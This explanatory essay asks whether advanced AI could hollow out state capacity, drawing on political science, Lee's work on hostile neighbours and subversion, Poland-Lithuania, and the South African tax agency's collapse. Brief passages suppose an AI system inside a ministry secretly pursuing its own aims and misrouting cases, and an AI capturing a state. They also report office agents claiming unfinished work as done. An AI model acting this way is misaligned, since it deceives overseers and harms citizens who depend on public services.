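# How advanced AI could weaken state capacity without open conflict

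## What state capacity is and how a state can lose it

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. Political scientists use the term to distinguish what a government decides to do from what its officials, tax collectors and police can get done. Much of their work concerns states that never built much capacity. A newer worry is that advanced AI could reduce capacity in states that have plenty of it, without a war or a coup.

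Hollowing out means that a state keeps its formal powers and institutions but loses the ability to govern with them. A country in that position might look normal for years, with parliament sitting, elections taking place on time and every law in force. But a woman who loses her job and applies for the benefit the law grants her might wait fourteen months without anyone opening her file. The tax office might send out demands but accept more or less whatever people declare, because it cannot tell which returns are true. A tenant might win a case against a landlord but never get the ruling enforced.

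### The three parts of capacity

Scholars have proposed at least seven dimensions of state capacity, many of which overlap. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, by the political scientists Hanson and Sigman, narrows these to three that are essential to a modern state.

Administrative capacity is the ability to gather information, decide cases and deliver services through competent officials. A passport office with this capacity sends the right passport to the right person within three weeks. Fiscal capacity is the ability to assess and collect taxes, for example by having employers deduct income tax from wages. Collecting income tax is better evidence of this capacity than collecting customs duties, because income tax requires records on millions of people, while a few officials at a port can collect duties. Coercive capacity is the ability to enforce the law and keep control of organised force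 within the territory. It shows when drivers pay parking fines because ignoring them would bring a heavier penalty, and when the police rather than a local militia answer emergency calls.

The payslip depends on all three. An employer can deduct the right tax only if the state can identify each worker and match the payment to a record. The tax pays for the clerks who keep the records and for the police and courts. Employers file every month because inspectors and courts can enforce the requirement. If the records deteriorate, cheating gets easier and revenue falls. The government then cuts staff, and the records get worse. So a failure in one office could in principle spread well beyond it.

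Hanson and Sigman fitted statistical models to 21 indicators of state capacity and could identify only one underlying dimension, as one would expect if the three parts of capacity support one another. This finding means that, across countries, states that are good at one thing tend to be good at the others. It doesn't show whether damage to one part weakens the others, or how quickly. Capacity can also be uneven within a single state, which may have an excellent tax office and a very poor land registry.

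### Size, legitimacy and control

A state can have high capacity without being large. Hanson and Sigman borrow an example from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama: the United States government takes on fewer tasks than many others, but has very strong power to make and enforce laws within that range. Among capable states, the level of taxation is mostly a policy choice. Similarly, a government doesn't lose capacity by choosing to abolish a housing benefit, but it has lost capacity if it keeps the benefit in law and cannot pay it. Outsourcing is a harder case because a free political choice can still lead to a loss of capacity. A ministry may hand a function to a company and find five years later that none of its remaining staff could take it back, a condition called supplier dependence.

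Legitimacy, the public's acceptance of the state's right to rule, is also distinct from state capacity. An occupying army can run an efficient census among people who detest it, and a popular new democracy may be unable to collect the rubbish. The two can move in opposite directions, but they affect each other, since people who think a tax is fair will pay it with less enforcement.

The most important distinction here is between what a state can do and who directs it. The sociologist Michael Mann separates the two in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). He defines despotic power as the range of things that the people at the top can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. His example is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory.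 A Roman or Chinese emperor could have a man nearby killed on a whim, but people who lived far from the palace were hard to reach. Leaders of modern democracies have less despotic power because they answer to voters, financiers and the law, but their states can tax wages at source, recall a mass of information about anyone and enforce their will within the day almost anywhere.

A state's despotic power and its reach can each be high or low, which gives Mann four types of state. Feudal states have little of either. Imperial states, such as Rome, have a lot of despotic power but little reach. Authoritarian states have a lot of both. Bureaucratic states, which include the capitalist democracies, have a long reach but little despotic power. More despotic power does not seem to extend a state's reach. Mann suspects that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sacrificed some reach for despotic power,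 since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

Researchers now use "state capacity" to mean something close to infrastructural power. Hanson and Sigman start from Mann's definition and leave out despotic power, which they treat as a feature of the regime. They also reject indicators that mix in elections or democratic accountability. In *The State Capacity Dataset*, they describe each indicator they chose.

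Mann writes that a bureaucracy has a high capacity to organise but cannot set its own goals; other people set them. A state could therefore fall under new control without losing any capacity. If a small group or an AI system came to direct a tax office that worked better than ever, citizens would have good reason for alarm, but the state would not have weakened in the sense used here. Capture and erosion are different harms, though a group or an AI system may well erode a state's capacity in order to capture it.

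Mann's history also gives a reason to doubt that AI will weaken states. Despotic power has risen and fallen over five thousand years, while infrastructural power has grown over the long run, helped by literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster communication. That record suggests a new information technology should strengthen the state. But Mann adds that none of these techniques belongs to the state. They spread through society as a whole, so they need not change the balance of power between the state and everyone else. Whether AI changes that balance will depend on who adopts it faster and for what, which we can't infer from the long-run trend.

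### How capacity builds up and runs down

Around 1910, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom raised an average of about 12% of national income in tax. By 2000 the figure was about 46%. To raise this much, governments had to create an income tax, an administration to run it, and later a system for deducting tax from wages, which Britain introduced in 1944.

*The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) treats state capacity as a stock built by past investment. In their model, a government inherits a fiscal capacity, which is the largest share of income it can tax. It cannot set a higher rate because people would shift their earnings into an informal sector that the tax office does not see. It also inherits a legal capacity, meaning courts, judges and property registers, which limits how well it can enforce contracts. Today's government can raise both limits,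 but only for its successor. The two investments usually reinforce each other. Better enforcement lets people borrow and produce more, so the same tax rate brings in more money and investing in tax collection becomes more worthwhile.

Nothing in that model wears out. Besley and Persson left decay aside to keep the algebra simple. The idea that capacity runs down enters with Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2010), in *Weak States And Steady States*, an early draft of a longer-run model in which a fraction δ of fiscal capacity disappears in every period:

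next period's τ = (1 − δ) × this period's τ + new investment

To see what this implies, take an invented rate of 5% a year. A state that can tax 40% of income and stops investing will be able to tax about 24% ten years later, with no change in the law. Standing still costs money too. If each unit of capacity costs c, the state must spend cδτ in every period just to keep what it has. When all remaining revenue goes to public services, the level of capacity at which the state can hold steady is

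τ = g / (ω − cδ)

where g is spending on public services per person and ω is income per person. The faster the decay, the more tax a state has to raise for the same services.

In the model, a state can also stay weak without facing an enemy if governments change often and few checks stop them from favouring their own supporters. Those in office then do not build a stronger tax system because they expect their rivals to use it to benefit themselves.

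All of this assumes a constant decay rate, δ, which the model does not estimate. In a real tax office, capacity presumably decays as experienced inspectors retire, registers go out of date, and evaders learn how the checks work. AI might speed up each of these, for instance if junior officials never learn a job that software does for them. It might also lower c by making good administration cheaper to build. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect would be larger.

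### Subversion and other causes of erosion

Some states lose capacity because another state deliberately weakens them. Foreign subversion is hostile action by one state inside another, short of war, meant to weaken it or change its policy. The historian Jill Kastner gives nearly this definition in Massari's *A Measure Short of War* (2026), a profile named after her book with William Wohlforth. Her list of methods includes propaganda, bribes, money for opposition groups, election meddling, sabotage and paramilitaries. Subversion differs from diplomacy, which is open, and from conventional war, which sends organised armies into battle. Kastner says states choose subversion because it costs little and they can scale it back if the victim threatens to retaliate. The political scientist Melissa Lee studies a narrower form, in which third-party proxies degrade the target state's authority over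 its territory, according to *Crippling Leviathan*, a review of her book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The state behind such a campaign is the sponsor, and the local group it empowers is the proxy.

*Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) distinguishes subversion, which manipulates what people and institutions do, from sabotage, which makes them worse at doing it. By that standard, much of what would damage a tax office is sabotage. The broader definition covers both, and it suits a question about capacity better because real campaigns often mix them.

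Subversion takes few resources because it relies mainly on the victim's own institutions. Maschmeyer (2021), in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value*, describes it as eroding a rival's sources of strength, or even turning them against the rival. He thinks most attempts are too slow, too weak or too erratic to matter much, because an operation that moves fast has less time to study its target, and one that aims for a large effect is harder to control.

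"Without open conflict" means that no other state wages open war on the weakening state and no faction openly seizes power by force. The phrase covers subversion, covert support for an armed group, and decline that nobody intended.

AI adds to the possible causes of lost state capacity because it can now do much of the work that offices do. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in late 2026 the best AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, score 98% on 52 office tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. When they misread a page, however, they usually report the work as done anyway. Agents do worse on messier work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested them on regular tasks of the research institute Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects,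 and the best agents scored 65%.

The backlog of unopened files at the benefits office could have several causes. A hostile state may have had agents submit a few hundred thousand plausible false claims. A company or a domestic faction may be responsible; for example, the firm that supplies the office's software may be holding back a repair until the ministry signs a new contract. An AI system inside the office could conceivably be pursuing its own aims and misrouting cases without anyone noticing. Or there may be no culprit, if claimants have begun to use AI to write longer and better appeals, the ministry has stopped training caseworkers because software drafts the decisions, and other offices have made the same sensible savings. The thesis of gradual disempowerment, that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation, mostly concerns this last kind of loss.

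These causes call for different remedies. A counterintelligence service might stop the false claims, but it can do nothing about a training budget. Yet from inside the office the causes could look alike, at least for a while, because sabotage aggravates friction that every organisation already has. A wartime American manual quoted by Rovner and colleagues recommended misfiling essential documents and applying every regulation to the letter, which some offices do without any saboteur. Officials can also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. After a train derailed in India in 2016 and killed 151 people, the railway minister alluded to sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan. Forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track, and investigators never filed charges.

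## Cross-country evidence that hostile neighbours weaken states

Officials inside one failing office may be unable to tell whether a hostile state is involved. The question is easier to answer across hundreds of places, because a researcher can check whether government is weaker where a hostile state can reach. Melissa Lee made this comparison for provinces along national borders in *The International Politics of Incomplete Sovereignty* (2018), which asked why so many governments lack effective authority over parts of their own territory. Lee argued that hostile neighbours are an underrated cause, whereas other scholars had pointed to domestic obstacles or to a lack of wars that would have forced governments to grow stronger. She developed the argument in her 2020 book, *Crippling Leviathan*.

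### Motive and means

Lee (2020), in *Melissa M. Lee's "Crippling Leviathan"*, a short essay about the book, expects subversion only where a sponsor has both a motive and a means. The motive is a serious policy clash, for instance when a neighbour plans to join an enemy alliance or claims some of the sponsor's land. The means is a local group willing to act as a proxy. Lee counts only empowering insurgents as subversion, so bribing a minister, which is on the list Kastner gave Massari, would not count.

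Subversion is cheap, and it is harder to see and trace than an invasion. A government that sends rifles to a neighbour's rebels can deny everything, whereas it would have to answer for the war if it sent its army over the border. The neighbour still has to devote money and attention to the rebellion.

Lee's earlier doctoral dissertation, *Mind the gap* (2015), describes a second strategy, coercion, which needs no proxy. A hostile state deters or compels its target into leaving some of its land ungoverned. China's conduct towards India in 2009 suggests how this might work. China blocked an Asian Development Bank plan for India because it included money for Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. China used no force, but India had to find the money for that project elsewhere.

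This runs against the sociologist Charles Tilly's famous argument that war made the state in Europe. Rulers needed armies to survive and money to pay them, so they built offices to count and tax people. Stronger neighbours absorbed many of the states whose rulers failed to do so. By Tilly's count, Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. If the same process still operated, a hostile neighbour should make a state stronger.

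Lee answers that the process depended on conquest. Since 1945 states have seldom been able to seize a neighbour's land and keep it, so weak states tend to survive and stay weak. Jesse Humpal, a US Air Force major who reviewed her work in Strategic Studies Quarterly, writes that in her view states now fight more over authority inside borders than over where the borders run.

Historians and political scientists also disagree about whether Tilly was right about the past. *Statemaking Lessons for International Relations Research* describes a split between scholars who consider war the most important event in the making of states and those who consider it one of several. Dincecco (2023), in *New Perspectives on State Formation*, reviews newer accounts, including Anna Grzymała-Busse's book on the medieval Church. The Church had a central hierarchy, great wealth and trained people, and it had a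 large influence on how European states developed.

Some evidence from after 1945 favours Tilly over Lee. *External Threats, Internal Challenges, and State Building in East Asia* reports that communist insurgencies pushed governments in the region to raise more revenue and build up the state, with lasting effects. This is a problem for Lee's account, in which foreign sponsors weaken states by supporting insurgencies. The effect may depend on what the rebels want. A movement that wants to take the capital gives a government a strong reason to improve tax collection, while one that wants to be left alone in a remote province may not.

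### Measuring a state's reach by people's ages

To test the theory, Lee needed a measure of state authority in individual provinces going back decades. Most ratings of government quality cover whole countries and rely on expert opinion, so she used the ages people gave in censuses, which census-takers had long recorded.

Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, explain why people's knowledge of their own age indicates how much contact they have with the state. People need to know their age when the government uses it to decide who can start school, vote, marry or draw a pension. The state also issues documents that show a date of birth, and its schools teach the arithmetic needed to work out an age from a year of birth. Where the state does little of this, people may have no use for an exact age. A Moroccan woman told a census-taker in 1971 that nobody had recorded births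 in her generation, and she could say only that she was 60 and had not reached 70.

People who don't know their age guess, and they favour round numbers. Demographers call the result age heaping: the census shows a crowd of people aged 40 and hardly anyone aged 41. The Myers index measures how large the heaps are. If everyone reports their true age, each final digit from 0 to 9 should account for about 10% of the population. Suppose instead that 20% of reported ages end in 0, 16% end in 5, and 8% end in each of the other eight digits. The zeros are 10 points too high, the fives are 6 points too high, and each of the others is 2 points too low. The index is half the sum of these gaps:

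½ × (10 + 6 + 8 × 2) = 16

Halving avoids counting people twice, since each person who wrongly reports an age ending in 0 is also missing from another digit. A score of 16 means that at least 16% of people gave a wrong age. Scores range from 0 to 90, reaching 90 if every reported age ends in the same digit.

The real calculation has another step to correct for deaths. Even where everyone knows their age, a population usually has more people aged 20 than 29, because some die in between. A count of everyone from 20 to 79 would therefore find slightly too many ages ending in 0 and too few ending in 9. In 1940 the actuary Robert Myers solved this by counting ten times, first from 20 to 79, then from 21 to 80, and so on up to 29 to 88. Each digit comes first in one count, so the advantage cancels out when the counts are added together.

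Lee and Zhang's scores vary widely between countries. Switzerland scored 0.15 in its 2000 census, while Sierra Leone scored 22 in 2004. France scored 0.3 in 2006, even though the post-war baby boom had left a large bulge in its age distribution.

The index can also be low when many people don't know their age. In a hypothetical example from Lee and Zhang, people in their twenties tend to report odd ages and people in their thirties tend to report even ones. Either group alone would score above 20, but together they score about 4 because their errors offset each other. A high score is therefore good evidence that many people don't know their age, while a low score is weaker evidence that they do.

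Lee and Zhang then checked the index against other signs of contact with the state. Across 49 countries, heaping was lower where parents registered more births, with a correlation of −0.72, or −0.67 after adjusting for national income. The link with literacy was about as strong. They also compared heaping with how many people had never tried to get an identity document, but in only 23 countries, and after adjusting for income that link was weak enough to be due to chance.

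Officials can also distort the data. A census-taker who doesn't want to walk to a hill village may invent its residents' ages. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) separates the Chinese state's ability to collect information from the distortions that officials add when they report it upwards. In a province with an insurgency, census-takers may have good reason to stay away, so some of the age heaping there could come from frightened officials instead of people who don't know their age. That would still be a sign of trouble for the state, though a more temporary one.

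The index measures only part of state capacity. Lee and Zhang call this part state presence, meaning how far contact with officials and rules affects people's decisions. They illustrate the difference with Italy, where in their view the state is inefficient and many people evade its laws, but people know the state well enough to take trouble over evading it. Presence is closer to legibility, which is how well a state's own records describe its people, land and economy. Legibility does seem to help with taxation. *No taxation without informational foundation*, by vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, uses cross-country statistics and the histories of Argentina and Chile to show that better information contributes to fiscal capacity. Still, accurate ages in a census don't show that the tax office collects what people owe or that the police answer calls.

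### Comparing border provinces

Lee's 2018 study covers 710 border provinces in 78 countries between 1960 and 2012. It compares provinces within the same country according to whether the state across the border is a rival. In a country with a friend to its west and a rival to its east, for example, the provinces on both borders share a constitution, a national income and a census bureau, so none of these can explain why people in the east report their ages less accurately.

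The two borders may differ in other ways. For example, the eastern one might run through mountains. Lee therefore adjusted for rugged terrain, distance from the capital, population density and whether a border divides an ethnic group, among other things.

She found that states have less authority in provinces next to a rival than in other border provinces. Princeton University's *Move over Fake News* (2018), a press release about the study, calls the effect "profound" and says it is especially strong where a border divides an ethnic group. That fits the theory, since a sponsor can more easily recruit people who have relatives across the border.

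The press release gives no number or margin of error for "profound". With 710 provinces, a study may detect a difference too small to matter much to residents. On the Myers index, a gap of one point between two provinces would mean that roughly one more person in a hundred had visibly misreported their age. A gap of ten points would be nearly half the difference between France and Sierra Leone. Either gap could count as evidence for Lee's theory, but only the larger one would make hostile neighbours one of the main reasons that states are weak.

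The measure also changes slowly. A woman who learned her date of birth at school in 1960 will still know it in 1980, even if rebels drove the teachers out in 1975. Lee and Zhang found that Rwanda's 1991 census was among the best in their data for a country of its income, although rebels had invaded from Uganda the year before. People had learned their ages in earlier, more peaceful years.

So heaping reflects how much contact people have had with the state over their whole lives. It is better at identifying provinces that a government never properly reached than provinces it has recently lost. This seriously limits its use for studying hollowing out, which happens to states that already have capacity. Lee's statistics may mostly show how hostile neighbours keep weak states weak.

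### Malaysia and Mindanao

The statistics can't show how a neighbour does the damage, so Lee paired them with a case study of Malaysia and the southern Philippines in the 1970s. Malaysia's motive was the Philippine claim to Sabah, a Malaysian territory on Borneo. It acted through the Moro National Liberation Front, a rebel movement among the Muslims of Mindanao and the nearby islands.

In the late 1960s the Philippine government secretly trained young Muslim men for an operation in Sabah. According to Inquirer's *Island of Contention*, the recruits decided to quit, and on 18 March 1968 soldiers took them to a remote spot on the island of Corregidor and killed them. One man escaped and told the story. Malaysia recalled its ambassador, and the killings radicalised Moro activists, including the academic Nur Misuari, who later helped found the Moro National Liberation Front. President Ferdinand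 Marcos declared martial law in 1972, and a brutal war followed.

According to Philippine sources, Malaysia supplied the rebels with weapons and trained some of them in Sabah and on the island of Pangkor. In Lee's account, as summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *How Hostile Neighbors Advance their Domestic and Foreign Policy Agendas*, the Philippine government consequently lost leverage, turned to military force and never regained complete control of Mindanao.

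The case fits the theory but also complicates it, because the Philippine government helped create both Malaysia's motive and its means. It pursued the claim to Sabah and plotted against Malaysia first, and its soldiers then committed a massacre that turned some of its citizens into potential proxies. A government can therefore partly control the supply of proxies by how it treats its own people.

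It is also hard to say how much of the damage came from Malaysia. Earlier research blamed economic, cultural and religious differences, which would have existed without foreign rifles. Even the extent of the plot is debated. Fernandez's *The Malaysian Plot* explores a possible conspiracy between Malaysian leaders, the Philippine Liberal Party and some Moro leaders. Lee's case makes it plausible that the rebellion would have been weaker without Malaysia, but nobody can observe how much authority Manila would then have had.

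The war also harmed Malaysia. Large numbers of refugees fled to Sabah, where they put pressure on security and public money. Lee's dissertation calls this kind of effect blowback. A sponsor that creates an ungoverned space next door sometimes weakens its own authority on its side of the border.

According to New Books Network, the book also covers Thai subversion of Cambodia in the 1980s, when Vietnam occupied the country. The Khmer Rouge had destroyed most of the Cambodian state before Vietnam invaded, so it would be difficult to isolate the harm that Thailand did.

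### Georgia, Ukraine and Estonia

Russia's dealings with Georgia, Ukraine and Estonia allow a cleaner comparison because the sponsor is the same each time. Humpal explains that Lee chose these three former Soviet republics for their different combinations of motive and means.

Georgia had both an extreme policy clash with Russia, according to Lee, and separatist movements in Abkhazia and South Ossetia that Russia could support. It lost control of most of both regions in the early 1990s.

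The Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, had long had many Russian speakers and close ties to Russia, so possible proxies had been there for years. Russia began to back armed separatists there only in 2014, when its motive changed after protesters drove out a president who had refused to sign an agreement with the European Union.

Estonia's policy clashed with Russia's, but Russia had no proxies there. For the first few years after independence, Estonia's government professed neutrality because Russia still had troops in the country. After the two sides agreed on the troops' withdrawal in 1994, Estonia applied to join NATO, and the following year it applied to join the European Union. Russia could accept the EU application but strongly opposed the NATO one. Russia never did in north-eastern Estonia what it did in the Donbas, although the region's location and many ethnic Russian residents make it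 look like a candidate. Lee argues that this was because Russia could find no local group to work through.

NATO protection can't fully explain Estonia's outcome, since Estonia joined only in 2004, after ten years outside the alliance in open disagreement with Russia. Estonia also differs from the other two countries in size, wealth and much else, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of all these differences.

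A bigger worry is how to tell in advance whether a proxy is available. Estonia had discontented Russian speakers. If analysts infer from the absence of a rebellion that these people weren't available as proxies, the theory can't be proved wrong. To avoid this, researchers would have to judge availability from earlier facts, such as whether a group had leaders, weapons or an organisation. Lee's statistical test comes closer to this standard because it uses whether a border divides an ethnic group, which doesn't depend on what happened later.

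Estonia also gives some support to Tilly's argument. To win admission to the Western alliances, partly for protection against Russia, its government modernised the army, privatised much of the economy and reformed its political institutions. The threat from a hostile neighbour that could not interfere inside the country seems to have spurred Estonia to build a stronger state. If so, an average across all hostile borders would combine states that the threat weakened with states that it strengthened.

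Estonia was also targeted in 2007, when waves of junk traffic overwhelmed the websites of its banks, newspapers and ministries during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. Estonian officials blamed Russia. This could count as subversion under Kastner's definition, but not under Lee's, because no insurgents were involved. Russia had no insurgents to work through in Estonia and may have tried other means, apparently with much less effect on the state.

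The other two cases cast doubt on Lee's 2018 description of subversion as a substitute for direct force. Russia fought an open war with Georgia in 2008 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Subversion may have let Russia postpone those wars, or helped it prepare for them. Either way, a government that finds proxies at work in its provinces can't assume that their sponsor has ruled out sending an army.

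### Other explanations for the pattern

Weak states may invite subversion. Rebels can organise more easily where the police never go, and a foreign sponsor will look for proxies there first. Lee and Zhang's own results provide some evidence for this concern, since countries with less state presence were more likely to have a civil war, even after allowing for economic conditions. Weak authority could therefore cause rebellion, which then attracts foreign support.

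The design of the 2018 study weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The study compares provinces by whether the neighbouring state is a rival, and a neglected province doesn't usually turn the country next door into an enemy. It sometimes does, because rebels who hide across a border can damage relations between two governments that had no earlier quarrel. Census data can't show whether the neglect or the rivalry came first, because most countries hold a census only about every ten years.

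Rivalry and weak authority may also share a cause. Rivals often quarrel over the border province, and the quarrel may date from a time when neither government had much control there. Old wars may have destroyed the province's schools and offices. Sometimes a government neglects a frontier on purpose. For decades after its 1962 war with China, India left much of its north-eastern border without good roads, partly because it feared that Chinese troops would use them. In that case, the mere presence of a hostile neighbour weakened the state's reach. Lee's statistics would include this effect, even though a covert campaign didn't cause it.

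Provinces with friendly neighbours may be a poor baseline too, because a hostile power from farther away may still be at work in them. If so, the measured effect of subversion is too small. The United States, for example, has often intervened far from its own borders, and Humpal points out that its interventions have perhaps left more weakened states behind. He raises this as a criticism of Lee's policy advice, because he assumes that she wants the United States to lead the effort against subversion. His main complaint about the book is that this advice is vague, and he considers the tasks it sets governments enormous.

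Dividing neighbours into rivals and others is also rather coarse. *Neighborhood Effect of Borderland State Consolidation* (2019) compares Myanmar's eastern borders with China and Thailand to its western borders with Bangladesh and India. It argues that a neighbour has more influence on a state's control of its borderlands when one of the two is much more powerful, and that the extent of this influence depends on relations between them. This supports the general claim that neighbours matter, but it doesn't repeat Lee's test.

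The hardest gap to fill concerns rich countries such as France and Switzerland, where the Myers index can hardly change because nearly everyone knows their age. A state like this could lose a great deal of administrative capacity with no change in its score. If the French benefits system stopped working, for example, people would still know their ages. Several rich countries no longer ask people their age at all and take it from a population register instead. Lee built her measure to find places where the state had little presence, and it works much better for that than for finding decline in a state that already reaches everyone.

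### Armed proxies and the comparison with AI

Lee's research covers conflict short of interstate war, so it provides little evidence about how states decline without armed violence. Princeton's press release described subversion as a form of statecraft that "doesn't involve force or war", but that description does not fit Mindanao in the 1970s or the Donbas, where fighting had killed more than 14,000 people before the full invasion. Neither case involved a declared war between two states, at least at first.

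The difference affects how states lose capacity. Armed rebels can kill a tax collector, or frighten the next one into staying in the capital. Teachers leave, the school shuts, and parents have nowhere to register a birth. The government then sends soldiers, who may drive more people towards the rebels. If AI systems in a ministry weakened the state, they would do so through software, budgets and staff rather than violence, probably while offices stayed open and safe to visit. The size of the effect in Lee's border provinces therefore can't be used to estimate what AI might do.

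The location of the damage also differs. The sponsors she studies weaken a state in a particular place, usually next to their own territory. A fault in a national benefits system would affect every province at once, so comparing areas near hostile borders with areas near friendly ones might show no difference, even if the damage were severe.

Some of Lee's argument doesn't depend on armed force, since coercion can also work through money and threats, as it did in the dispute over the Asian Development Bank's plan. The distinction between motive and means is useful for any hostile act, and it gives a government two things to look for. Lee also defines an ungoverned space as one where the state's authority is absent, though other people may be in charge. Rebels often settle disputes and collect taxes, and residents may get used to dealing with them instead of the government. People could also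 stop relying on a public office, without any violence, because a company or an AI service did the same job faster. Whether anyone in that case would be acting as a proxy is a theoretical question, because Lee's provincial data end in 2012 and the rivals in them were states.

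## Historical cases in which covert weakening worked or failed

Armed rebels did most of the damage in the border provinces that Lee studied. In other cases, a state lost capacity mainly because of people who legally held office in its own institutions. Two of the best documented are Poland-Lithuania in the eighteenth century and South Africa's tax agency after 2014. These cases are closer to what AI might do than the fighting in Mindanao, although force played a large part in Poland-Lithuania.

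### Poland-Lithuania

In 1700 the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe. Its nobles elected the king and sent deputies to a parliament, the Sejm. Under the liberum veto, any single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. The nobles valued the veto as protection against kings who wanted to rule alone. This weakness existed long before Russia had much influence in Warsaw. A deputy first used the veto to break up a Sejm in 1652.

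Russia's opportunity came in 1715, when Polish nobles rose against King Augustus II, who also ruled Saxony and had brought Saxon troops into Poland-Lithuania. Peter the Great offered to mediate and sent an envoy and an army. The Sejm accepted the settlement in a one-day session on 1 February 1717, with Russian soldiers nearby and no chance for deputies to debate. Poles call it the Silent Sejm. The settlement limited the army to 24,000, with 18,000 for Poland and 6,000 for Lithuania. The actual number of soldiers was lower, because the limit counted units of pay and an officer drew several. Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 soldiers by 1740.

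Many nobles were content with this because a small army kept their taxes low and left the king unable to coerce them. The settlement also gave the army a permanent tax income for the first time. But the Commonwealth could now raise more soldiers or money only if the Sejm approved and nobody broke up the session.

For nearly fifty years, foreign powers could usually block reforms in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth by bribing members of its parliament, the Sejm. They needed only one willing deputy, because any deputy could end a session and void its legislation by objecting. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1720 to protect the Commonwealth's constitution, which in practice meant keeping the state weak. Augustus III, whom Russian troops had helped to the throne, reigned for thirty years, and only one Sejm in that time passed any laws. Several of the others had met to enlarge the army. At one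 of these, in 1744, a deputy displayed money that he said Prussian agents had paid him to wreck the session. Polish magnates sometimes broke up a Sejm for their own reasons, such as denying a rival family a success, so nobody can say how many sessions would have failed without foreign money.

Bribes stopped being enough in 1764, when reformers found ways around the veto. They set up commissions to run the treasury and the army, and introduced a general customs duty that nobles would have to pay too. Frederick II of Prussia responded by setting up a customs post on the Vistula and using guns to force Polish boats to pay a toll until the Commonwealth gave up the duty. In October 1767, with Russian troops around Warsaw, Catherine II of Russia's ambassador had four leading opponents, two of them bishops, seized and sent to Russia. In 1768 the Sejm accepted a treaty in which Russia guaranteed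 the constitution, including the veto, so any serious reform would now break an agreement with a state that had an army in the country.

A revolt against Russian control began almost at once and lasted four years. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly 30% of the Commonwealth's territory in the first partition. The Commonwealth then nearly recovered. While Russia was fighting the Ottomans, the Sejm voted in 1788 for an army of 100,000. It taxed noble land at 10% the next year, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the veto. The army had grown to roughly 60,000 by 1792, when a group of Polish magnates invited Russia to invade and it did. Two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, ended the state.

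The Commonwealth first lost the ability to make laws, which left it unable to adjust its taxes or army. Some people raised the alarm, including Stanisław Konarski, a priest and educator who published a four-volume attack on the veto in the early 1760s. But only the Sejm could lawfully abolish the veto, and the veto stopped the Sejm from acting. Covert means worked well while few Poles sought reform, but both serious attempts at reform, in the 1760s and from 1788, ended only after a neighbour used or threatened force.

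### South Africa's revenue service

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) started with far more capacity. An International Monetary Fund review in 2014 found that it met good international practice on 15 of 27 indicators and was one step below on 11 of the other 12. Four years later, a retired judge, Robert Nugent, led an inquiry into its collapse. The Nugent Commission's *Final Report* (2018) describes a "premeditated offensive" against SARS by its new commissioner, Tom Moyane, and the local office of the consultancy Bain & Company.

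Bain's local head, Vittorio Massone, first met Moyane in October 2013, when Moyane hoped to get the job. Bain had already prepared 26 slides about transforming SARS, using only public sources. The two men met at least seven times before Bain bid for any work at SARS. One presentation, on Moyane's first hundred days, included a slide about identifying individuals "to neutralize". Bain's lawyers gave an innocent explanation for that slide, but Nugent did not accept it.

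Moyane took office in September 2014 and immediately halted a programme that had been modernising the agency's computer systems for a decade. Barry Hore, the chief operating officer who had driven it, resigned on 1 December. On 18 December Moyane announced changes that in effect disbanded the anti-corruption unit, which a government audit in 2010 had ranked the best of 85. Consultants' bids for a "diagnostic" review of SARS were due the same day. Bain won this work by charging about R2.4 million, half its usual rates. It then got the R164 million contract to restructure the agency, without competition.

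The new structure displaced about 200 managers and scattered teams that had worked together. The Large Business Centre, which dealt with the companies that paid about 30% of all revenue, had kept lawyers, auditors and industry specialists in one place. Bain's plan moved the lawyers to a legal division and the auditors to an audit division, so nobody had a full picture of any large taxpayer. A unit that investigated organised crime disappeared, and its staff learned this when they saw they were not on the new chart. The number of signatures officials needed for an order to preserve a group of companies' assets rose from between four and six to between eight and twelve. Customs inspections took two days in 2013 and 23 days by 2018.

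Revenue fell short of the forecast made before each financial year by growing amounts: R7.3 billion in 2014/15, R11.3 billion in 2015/16, R30.7 billion in 2016/17 and about R49 billion in 2017/18. The total is roughly R98 billion, which is presumably the "R100bn hole" in BusinessLIVE's *Sars commissioner should be apolitical, says Nugent* (2018). The restructuring can't have caused all of it. Randall Carolissen, a SARS official, told the commission that revenue depends first on the economy, then on tax policy and compliance. He thought falling compliance and internal inefficiency had a "massive impact", but the total doesn't show how much of the shortfall each cause produced. It could also understate the damage, because a forecast made in 2017 would already have allowed for some of the decline in collection since 2014.

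Several people could have stopped this, but each saw only a small part of it. The finance minister approved a process for hiring consultants without knowing that Moyane and Bain had planned the outcome. The procurement committee heard that the second contract would be opened to other bidders. The advisory board approved the new structure after a presentation of about an hour, and its chairman admitted that he hadn't known what the old one was. Inside SARS, many of those who might have objected had left, and others were afraid. For a year, the public had also read newspaper stories about a "rogue unit" under the previous management, which the newspaper later withdrew. Moyane could also point to revenue, which passed R1 trillion for the first time under him, though inflation alone would have taken it there eventually. Nugent recommended an inspector-general for SARS and, according to Fin24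 (2018), thought one would probably have prevented much of the damage.

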